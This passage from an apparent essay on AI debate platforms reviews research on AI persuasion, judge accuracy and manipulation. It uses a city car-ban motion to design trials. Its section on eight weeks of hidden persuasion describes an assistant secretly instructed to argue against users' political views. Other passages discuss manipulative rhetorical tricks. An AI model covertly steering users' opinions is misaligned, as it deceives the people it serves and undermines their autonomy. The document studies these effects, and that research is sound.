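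The experiment leaves out the main protection that a debate offers, which is the opponent's chance to reply. The other side's speeches stayed the same after the rewrite, so the opponent couldn't point out the false choice or object to the jargon. The result shows that judges are vulnerable, but not whether or how much a live opponent would have reduced the effect.

The first-speaker advantage mentioned earlier, 63% accuracy against 41%, is uncertain because each story had only one speaking order. Among people who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. Speaking first may have helped, or the stories may have differed in difficulty, and "The Missing Briefcase", at 29%, may just have been a hard case. Running every story in both orders would have helped separate these explanations. Rotating the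 speakers is still a sensible precaution.

Overall, these judges were right about 52% of the time, but this doesn't contradict the favourable experiments. The researchers chose the person earlier readers had found most suspicious as the innocent suspect. They also didn't ask anyone for a verdict without a debate, and accuracy in that case might have been 35%.

Debate improved accuracy by seven to ten points in the two experiments that asked people before and after the debate, while rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by almost nine points. Tricks used only by the side with the wrong answer could therefore erase most of the benefit. The effects might roughly cancel if both sides used them, but nobody has tested that. The favourable results therefore apply best to debates in which an organiser has made the sides equal in length and skill. The word limits in the car-ban debate already remove most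 of the scope for verbosity.

Confidence was also a much worse guide to accuracy in the detective stories. Khan and colleagues found that people who were at least 75% sure after a debate were right 94% of the time. In the detective experiment, people who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. A platform shouldn't assume that a resident who feels sure after a debate has good reason to.

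### Searching or chatting instead

A debate takes some effort to set up, so it ought to work better than simpler ways of learning about an issue. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) compared two simpler ways by asking 194 people to research one of four disputed statements, such as "Bottled water should be banned", using either a search engine or a chatbot. Before and after, participants listed arguments for and against the statement and explained their own opinion.

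The two tools did equally well. Search users listed 2.58 new arguments on average and chatbot users 2.77. Their explanations scored 2.85 and 2.82 out of 4 for coherence and for mentioning more than one perspective. About two-thirds of each group didn't change their opinion. The one clear difference was that chatbot users spent about eight minutes on the task and search users five and a half.

The experiment didn't include a debate, so it can't show whether one would do better. It also had no comparison group that listed arguments twice without learning anything in between. Most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments the second time, so some of the "new" ones may be things they already knew but hadn't written down. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can measure learning about a disputed question without deciding who is right. It also sets a target, since a debate about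 a car ban would have to teach people more than two or three new arguments to do better than a few minutes with a search engine.

### What to measure when there is no right answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* avoids political questions because a debate might change people's minds about them without showing that anyone was judging better. Experiments on one-sided AI conversations have the same limitation, since a shift in opinion looks the same whether people learned something or were misled. Warmer feelings between opposing groups are welcome but aren't the same as understanding. An organiser who wants to know whether a debate informs people needs to measure more than changes in opinion or feeling.

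**Knowledge of arguments** is the easiest to measure. Participants list every argument they know for each position, and a marker counts the distinct ones. Simple counting gives a silly argument the same weight as a decisive one, so the marker should check answers against lists of main points written by supporters of each position. The measure also overstates how much people learn from any format that presents arguments, because they can repeat what they have just read without understanding it.

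**Stating the other side** is harder to fake. A resident who supports the ban writes the best case she can for leaving things as they are, and people who hold that view say whether they would sign it. She has to know which arguments matter to them, not just which ones exist. Good writers will do better, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

**Calibration** still works for the factual parts of the dispute. Participants say how likely it is that each of a dozen checkable statements is true, and the organiser calculates their Brier scores. This can reveal harm that the other measures miss, such as when someone learns ten arguments from a debate but also becomes certain of three false statistics.

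**Stability over time** measures whether a view formed during the debate lasts. If a resident moves from 40 to 70 in favour of the ban and is back at 40 a month later, the debate probably affected her only temporarily. Stability alone doesn't show good judgement, because a person who ignores all evidence also has stable opinions, and someone who reads a good article after the debate ought to change her mind. It is therefore informative only alongside the other measures and in comparison with a control group. None of the experiments in this section asked participants for their views again later.

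### A small trial for the car-ban motion

The trial needs three groups, with residents assigned at random. The first group goes through the car-ban debate. The second reads a plain briefing on all three positions, which the same model writes from the same documents. The third reads an article of similar length about something unrelated, such as the history of the city's library. Comparing the first group with the third shows whether the debate teaches people anything, and comparing it with the second shows whether the debate format adds anything beyond the information itself.

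Consultancy would be a poor comparison because an adviser who argues only for the ban will leave people knowing less about the other two positions, so the debate would win almost automatically. For a fair comparison with the briefing, both should have about the same number of words and go through the same fact-checker. Briefing readers should also be able to ask one question and get an answer of up to 240 words, the same total as three debaters answering in 80 words each.

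The detective experiment shows the risk of relying on a handful of transcripts. If all the residents read the same debate, the trial would test that debate rather than the format. The organiser should generate 12 debates, two for each of the six possible speaking orders, and 12 briefings. With ten residents for each, every group has 120 people and the whole trial has 360. People who read the same transcript will tend to give similar answers, and the analysis has to allow for that.

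Before reading, residents only rate each position from 0 to 100. Asking them to list arguments or judge facts at this stage would tell them what to look out for. Afterwards, the organiser measures the following:

| Outcome | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the other side (main outcome) | Write 100 words for the position they rated lowest | Three supporters of that position rate it from 1 to 7 |
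| Knowledge of arguments | List arguments for and against each position | Number that match supporters' own lists |
| Calibration | Give the chance that each of 12 statements is true | Average Brier score |
| Stability | Rate the positions again on the day and four weeks later | Size of the change between the two |
| Opinion | The same ratings | Recorded, but not counted as success or failure |

The supporters who rate the written cases should not know which group a writer was in, and the organiser should mix in a few cases by people who really hold the view. Residents should write in a supervised room, because otherwise they could have a chatbot write the case. Half of the 12 statements should be false, and some should test whether residents are misled by the kind of statistics a debater might use. One false statement could be that road injuries in the neighbouring city's centre and ring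 road combined fell by a quarter, when they fell only from 110 to 108.

The organiser has to name the main outcome in advance to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one turned out well. Yu and colleagues calculated that two groups with 202 people in total would have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference, about half a standard deviation, even with a stricter threshold to allow for two tests. They had to exclude about one participant in nine. At that rate, 120 people per group would leave just over 100, which is enough for the main outcome. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on arguing for and against one's own view lost a third of its participants within two weeks. If the same share don't come back after four weeks, about 70 per group will remain, and the trial could then detect only fairly large differences in stability.

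Suppose the written cases average 4.6 out of 7 after the debate, 4.5 after the briefing and 3.9 after the library article, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If all 360 people finish and sharing transcripts makes little difference, the debate scores 0.7 points higher than the article (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 1.1) and 0.1 points higher than the briefing (about −0.3 to 0.5). The debate has clearly helped people understand a view they reject, but the briefing may help just as much. The city should publish the briefing unless the debate does better on calibration or many more residents would choose to read the debate.

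## Measuring how far AI argument moves people

In the trial for the car-ban motion, the organiser records changes in opinion without counting them as success or failure. The size of those changes still matters because, if the city puts the ban to a vote, a debate that moves most of its readers towards one side could affect the result, even if nobody intended it to.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment that resembled a formal debate. It paired 900 participants with either another person or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side, and the opponent argued the other. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before they knew their side and again after the debate. Some opponents, human and machine, also received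 the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no details. The difference was about 0.36 points on the five-point scale, so the higher odds don't mean that GPT-4 was almost twice as persuasive. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage could have been due to chance. Human opponents who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

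In every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal details about them, participants tended to move towards the side they were arguing. The human opponents GPT-4 was compared with were therefore unpersuasive on average. A resident who reads a debate without arguing a side may not harden her views in this way.

GPT-4 is a very old model, and its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage. Personal details mattered little in the much larger 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The GPT-4 experiment is still a useful example of how to test persuasion in a debate, but its numbers are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

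### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with people who were good at persuasion and had strong reasons to try. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or a model without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers instructed the persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to rely on information.

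| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, no debater's estimated effect exceeded the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

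The format favored the models because the human persuaders had to type to strangers, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't start a message while waiting for a reply. People might be more persuasive when canvassing in person, and more persuasive still when talking to a friend.

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The models' lead shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the models in the same experiment. (The 4.6 in the table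 uses an average over all three.)

Limiting the models' speed and length reduced their lead more than coaching the human debaters did. The models had been writing 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the models' estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

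Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Length seems to have mattered, because the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

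### What word limits can and cannot do

If the resident interjects once, the car-ban schedule limits each debater to 630 words and 16 factual claims. That is much closer to the restricted model in these experiments, which wrote about 350 words and made 12 claims per conversation, than to the unrestricted version, which wrote about 1,900 words and made 37 claims. The resident still reads up to 1,890 words in total, about as much as one unrestricted model would write, but those words are divided among three opposing debaters.

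Word limits are usually meant to be fair to the debaters, but these results suggest that they also partly protect listeners from a debater that persuades by sheer volume. The restricted models still moved people by nearly ten points. Participants also rated these models about 12 points lower out of 100, both for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants had learned, so cutting a 150-word opening to 40 would be a poor choice for an organiser who wants to inform people.

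The program has to enforce word limits itself, by counting the words and returning any speech that is too long. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked models for messages of a certain length, some kept writing too much and others too little, so the researchers had to adjust each model's target every day. In a debate between different models, the same instruction could give one position more words than another.

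Speed matters more when the resident is practising arguing herself. If she needs a minute and a half to type 54 words and the model answers at once with 294, she will spend the session failing to keep up. The model should write about as much as she does and take about as long to reply.

### Voters in three countries

In a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters during real election campaigns to talk to a chatbot that promoted one candidate or the other. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, although Czarnek, one of the researchers, gave this figure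 as 2.3 in an interview with Science in Poland. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which about 500 people discussed with a chatbot. That measure is a closer comparison for the car ban than a presidential election is, because most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump by the autumn of 2024, whereas a resident may have given a car ban little thought.

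People can rate a candidate differently without changing their vote. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched when asked how they would vote that day (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). In the American contest, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the same article, Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who wrote a commentary on the research, said a chatbot could make people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. About a third of the effect remained after a month (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

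In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts. A model did the fact-checking, but Lin and colleagues also found the gap when politically balanced groups of laypeople rated the claims, which makes bias in the fact-checking model a less likely explanation. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. A model trained on fewer good arguments for a position may run out of accurate claims to make for it sooner.

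Giving both sides of a debate the same instruction to be honest therefore won't make them equally accurate. If fact-checking makes the debater for the status quo withdraw more claims than its opponents, its speeches will probably persuade less. That is fair if there is no evidence for those claims, but unfair if the evidence exists and the model wasn't able to cite it. Before launch, the organiser should ask supporters of the status quo to review the withdrawn claims and supply better sources where they can.

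### Differences between models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The first ran in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants qualify for the lower university fees that states offer their residents. A video made by human advocates raised it by 13.5 points. The models raised opposition to a proposed $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. The estimate for a campaign advertisement, adapted from an earlier experiment, was 5.9 points.

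The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and answered questions. A campaign choosing between them would also need to consider reach, since far more people will watch a short video than hold a conversation. The differences between the models are more useful to a debate organiser. Claude was the most persuasive on both issues, leading the weakest model by 3.6 points on university fees and 4.2 on the minimum wage.

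All of these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. The instruction to use facts affected the models differently. In the first experiment it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three improved by less than two points each. Over both experiments, Chen and colleagues concluded that the instruction helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. So if two different models debate the car ban, the same instructions could strengthen one side and weaken the other. An organiser who changes the wording of the instructions should test every debater again.

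### From opinions to actions

All these results concern people's stated opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, also measured what people did. Models talked with British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they went to another website and entered a name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points respectively.

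The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the worst of the eight for getting them to sign, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

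These results do not establish that opinions and actions are unrelated. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.55, and with eight conditions the uncertainty is even greater. The comparison was also between conditions, so it does not show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A car-ban debate could therefore leave average opinion unchanged and still lead hundreds of existing supporters to sign a petition. To measure such effects, an organiser could offer participants real petitions for all three positions at the end of a trial and count the signatures in each group.

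The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the second to compare canvassers with AI, also measured action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6p per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3p. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither effect was detectable. The stakes were also small, so the result may not carry over to larger sacrifices such as giving up a car.

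### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all of this research, the experimenters paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They built a general-purpose assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups.

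One group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The second and third groups used an unmodified assistant, but people in the third also had one conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the hidden persuasion moved it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

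Participants seldom saw the hidden arguments. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. After only a third of the group had seen one in five weeks, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics halfway through the study. Exposure would have been even lower without these additions. The hidden arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a conversation with a hidden argument, compared with 212 in the open one.

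Low exposure doesn't fully explain why hidden arguments moved people less than open conversation did. For people who received a hidden argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

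Part of the remaining difference probably comes from timing. Participants rated basic income immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen a hidden argument days or weeks earlier, so "ten times" compares a fresh effect with one that had mostly faded. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving it was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people weren't randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive.

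### Why a debate platform resembles the open conversation

A resident who opens a car-ban debate has chosen the topic, set aside the time and agreed to read arguments about it, which the hidden persuader could rarely get people to do. Each debater can also use all of its 630 words on the motion, so 0.36 is a better starting point than 0.034 for estimating how far a debater could move her.

Another test by Velez and colleagues supports this. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant. They instructed it either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The mild slant of the favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

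People can be persuaded by a chatbot even when they know it is meant to persuade them, as Lin and colleagues' participants were, according to Nature Asia (2025). Knowing may still weaken the effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a statement of the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, while a label saying that it was an AI made no difference. The car-ban debaters' assigned positions are on the screen from the start, which should have some of the same effect.

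Three other differences suggest a smaller shift. The resident spends most of the session reading, and in the 2025 experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. People who volunteer for a political debate also tend to be more interested in politics than paid participants, and such people are usually harder to persuade. Most importantly, the resident hears replies to the arguments, whereas the open conversation had only one chatbot, which always argued against the participant.

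### The dispute over missing real-world effects

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If 15 minutes with one can move opinions by ten points, why has there been no obvious large shift in public opinion?

These experiments may measure something that seldom happens outside them. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, about 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Persuasion experiments have long found larger effects than campaigns achieve. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less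 than one percentage point.

A company that tried hidden persuasion might also lose customers. Participants given the secretly instructed assistant rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment.

But the absence of an upheaval is weak evidence that AI argument has little power. We shouldn't expect opinion to move towards one side of an issue if developers don't instruct their chatbots to push it. The eight-week experiment did include such an instruction, but it allowed at most one mention per relevant conversation. A determined company could also train its model to persuade or give it slanted sources. The estimated effect on the imagined vote is small but uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and a shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections.

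The two sides of this dispute are mostly answering different questions. The survey experiments estimate how far an argument moves someone who engages with it, while the eight-week experiment estimates how far an attempt at persuasion moves everyone it is aimed at. A city needs both figures. Suppose it has 100,000 voters, 2,000 of them use the debate platform, and the debates raise support for the ban among those users by a net five percentage points. The ban gains 100 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. If the council sends every household a link and 30,000 people take part, the ban gains 1,500 votes, or 600 if the vote is a month later and 40% of the effect remains.

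A small platform can therefore have a large effect on its users and almost none on the city. Its effect on the city grows as soon as the council promotes it, so a small audience is not a safeguard the organiser can rely on.

### Whether opposing persuaders cancel out

The net gain in that example was five points even though someone in the debate argued against the ban. The effects of AI persuasion don't necessarily cancel when both sides have it, although people are often reassured that they will. If they did, a debate would be the safest way to present persuasive models.

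Few experiments have put opposed AI persuaders in front of the same listeners, and none appears to have been a randomised trial that measured the net change in opinion on a contested political question. *Shaping Opinion* (Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this format. In that study, 120 adolescents and 25 adults watched AI characters with different personalities debate technology regulation aloud, with a human moderator. Afterwards, the audience no longer agreed on how to govern the technology, and demand for regulation had risen. The adults rated the debate as more sincere than comparable human discussion.

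Those changes suggest that a debate among models can change an audience's views. But Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues didn't assign people at random to watch a debate or do something else, so an hour spent thinking about AI regulation without a debate might have had the same effect. The result about sincerity comes from only 25 people.

Experiments on factual questions provide better evidence, and in them the two sides' effects don't cancel out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates with the same model on both sides moved more people towards the right answer than away from it, which is what an organiser should want. In the detective-story debates, undesirably, the advantage went to whichever side used rhetorical tricks. Exact cancellation would not be good either, because when a true claim and a false one are equally persuasive, the listener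 ends up where she started and gains nothing from hearing the truth.

Some listeners are also easier to move in one direction than the other. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income 0.42 standard deviations against it, but opponents only 0.22 towards it. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and the two groups may differ in many ways. If the difference is real, two equally skilled persuaders on opposite sides could still change the overall balance of opinion.

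Unequal skill is easier to work through. Suppose the car-ban debate has only two positions, the ban and the status quo, with equally good cases, and 48% of residents support the ban at the start. A stronger model defends the ban and a weaker one defends the status quo. Without an opponent, the stronger model would raise support for the ban by 14 percentage points, and the weaker one would lower it by 10. This four-point gap is about as large as the one between the best and worst models in the August 2025 comparison. The result of a debate between the two models depends on how rebuttals work.

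| What rebuttals do | Gain for the ban | Gain for the status quo | Final support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 10 | 52% |
| Each halves the other side's effect | 7 | 5 | 50% |
| The stronger model removes half of its opponent's effect, the weaker removes 30% | 9.8 | 5 | 52.8% |

In the second row, opposition shrinks the net shift from four points to two. In the third, the stronger model is also better at rebuttal, and the net shift grows to 4.8 points. An opponent can therefore make an imbalance larger than simple subtraction would suggest. No experiment has shown which row is closest to reality.

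If the organiser swaps the two models in the third case, support falls to 43.2%. Assigning positions at random makes the two outcomes equally likely, so average support stays at 48% over many debates, but each resident's opinion still depends partly on which model argues which side.

Two of the three debaters in the full debate argue for change, which creates another imbalance even if all three are equally skilled. The organiser should therefore measure support for each position separately and also check whether the debate moves people away from the status quo.

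To test cancellation directly with the two-position version, researchers would randomly assign residents to four groups. One would read only the debater for the ban, another only the debater for the status quo, a third the full debate, and the fourth the article about the library. The two models would swap positions in half the debates. If ratings from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 20 after adjusting for residents' starting views, about 400 residents per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between the full debate and the article.

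Suppose the full debate then shows a shift of 0.5 points towards the ban, with a confidence interval from about −2.3 to 3.3. The organiser could rule out a large net effect but couldn't say that the two sides' effects had cancelled exactly. The organiser should also report how far individuals moved, since shifts in opposite directions can average to nearly zero.

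## Deciding whether it is right to offer such a platform

Even if the organiser's trials show that the car-ban debate teaches residents something and doesn't push opinion far in any direction, the organiser still has to decide whether to offer it. Many objections to machine debaters concern how they persuade people and who controls them, and showing that opinion shifts little on average doesn't address them.

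### The case for offering debates

Many people rarely hear a good argument for a position they reject. If all the resident's friends cycle, she may know the case for cars only from their jokes about it. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". He thought this ignorance left people unable to justify even their correct opinions.

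Some people seek out opposing arguments. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users according to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Hearing the other side can also soften people's views. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), AI-written opposing arguments moved people 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the other side. A single generic message worked as well as personalised messages or interactive chats, so the resident may benefit from access to the argument alone. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that people may listen to an argument from an AI that they would ignore from a person, but warns that AI messages could also increase polarisation.

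Supporters also value the chance to practice disagreeing without social consequences. An employee may regret trying out a half-formed objection on her manager, but she can try it on a model without harming her standing at work. This could most help people who now keep quiet. But practice with a model leaves out part of the skill, because disagreeing with a person includes coping when that person is hurt or angry.

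Finally, supporters see debate as a remedy for one-sided content. People already get political information from partisan feeds and from chatbots that give a single answer, so a debate is an improvement if it is less one-sided than those. But the people who most need such debates may never open one. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

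### Persuasion and manipulation

The most common objection is that a platform full of skilled debaters will manipulate its users. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. Simon similarly argues that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject, while manipulation deceives them.

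El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is more useful for a debate because it also covers tricks that involve no false statement. "Nobody who loves their children would drive past a school" contains nothing to fact-check, but it pressures the resident without giving her a reason.

Persuasion can cause harm through its process or its outcome. Suppose a debater uses true facts about local buses to persuade a nurse to sell her car, and the bus company then cancels the night service. The outcome harms her even though nobody manipulated her. A rule against manipulation wouldn't have protected her, so debaters should also be open about what could go wrong with the plans they argue for.

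El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about exercise and also shames the client about their body. They therefore list specific mechanisms to look for, several of which apply to debaters. Flattery builds trust that the argument doesn't justify. It is deceptive for a model to claim expertise from a career it hasn't had. They think personalisation does little harm by itself but makes other tricks more effective.

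Cherry-picking is also on the list, and it is harder to remove because an assigned position practically requires it. A debater arguing for a ban will choose evidence that favours one. The best defence of this practice is the one lawyers give, that the other side will supply what is missing. That holds only when the opponent is capable and has the same documents, so equal preparation matters for honesty as well as fairness.

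The hardest case is deciding whether sheer volume of argument is manipulative. A debater that makes many true claims has given the listener only reasons, and nobody calls a book manipulative because it is long. But the unrestricted models that beat elite debaters made 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, which leaves the listener about 23 seconds per claim. She may give up checking and assume that anyone with so many facts is probably right.

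El-Sayed and colleagues say that using technical language the audience can't understand veers into "manipulation masked as rational persuasion". They don't extend this to the volume of argument, but a claim the listener has no time to check isn't much more use to her than one she can't understand. A long argument would then be manipulative if it works because she can't check it. An organiser could test this by giving half the participants the speeches at normal speed and the other half the same speeches with sources, unlimited time and an instruction to check several claims. If opinions shift much less in the second group, the speeches were persuading people partly because they couldn't check the claims.

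The car-ban debate doesn't obviously pass. It allows 48 factual claims in about eight minutes of reading, or one every ten seconds. In its favour, the resident can pause, she sees a source beside each claim, and every debater faces two opponents with reasons to object. If the trial shows that residents rarely open a source, the organiser should allow fewer claims.

### Arguments that nobody in the debate believes

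Mill would have objected that the debater for the ban argues for it only because the program assigned it that position. He thought a person had to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and do their utmost for them. Hearing them from one's own teachers, who present them alongside refutations, wasn't enough.

Yet Mill ends the same paragraph with an exception for important truths that have no opponents. In that case, he wrote, people should imagine opponents and supply them with the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. So he cared about the quality of the arguments as well as the sincerity of the speaker, and a model may be able to provide good arguments. But the car ban has plenty of real opponents, and Mill would presumably have sent the resident to them first.

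The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters, and she describes one experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant discussed a compensation case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. In some groups, another person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from paraphrases of what others had said. Devil's advocates mainly led people to think of more support for their original view rather than explore alternatives.

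In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared the number and quality of solutions people produced with a real dissenter and with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose known opinion matched the assigned role, one whose known opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The real dissenter did better than all three. The comparison with the first kind is especially awkward for a debate platform because it suggests that assigning the role does damage even when the speaker agrees with it. Giving each model the position it already leans towards would therefore not solve the problem.

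In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A debater instructed never to concede seems to present much the same problem.

These experiments involved small groups of people, and only the dissenter was playing a role. In the car-ban debate, all three speakers are playing roles, so no single position has the handicap. Assigned dissent may also be better than none, and its form seems to matter. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups plan a complex task using either a devil's advocate or a method that sets opposing plans against each other. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer.

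The persuasion experiments don't answer this objection, because changing your mind isn't the same as thinking more widely. The organiser can measure wider thinking by borrowing Nemeth's method. After the debate, residents list their thoughts about the car ban, and a marker counts those that don't appear in the transcript. Each debater's case should also end with a link to a statement by people who hold that position, so that residents can argue with someone who believes it.

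### Power over the motions and the models

Most of the tests in earlier sections examine debates that have taken place, so they can't detect debates that the organiser didn't allow. A council might hold a fair debate on banning residents' cars while rejecting a motion to cut its own fleet, and every transcript would pass an audit. Publishing the rejected motions with reasons would at least make such choices visible. A council that has already announced a ban also shouldn't word the debate's positions alone.

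The choice of model raises a bigger problem because one company's model may run debates in hundreds of cities. Suppose each model's lean typically shifts net support for a motion by two percentage points in one direction or the other. If one model serves every city, the typical national shift is also two points. If 100 cities of equal size use 100 models with unrelated leans, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical national shift is 2/√100, or 0.2 points. But models' leans are often similar. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the typical national shift with 100 models is still about 1.4 points. Using several providers is worthwhile, but it reduces the shift much less when their models lean the same way.

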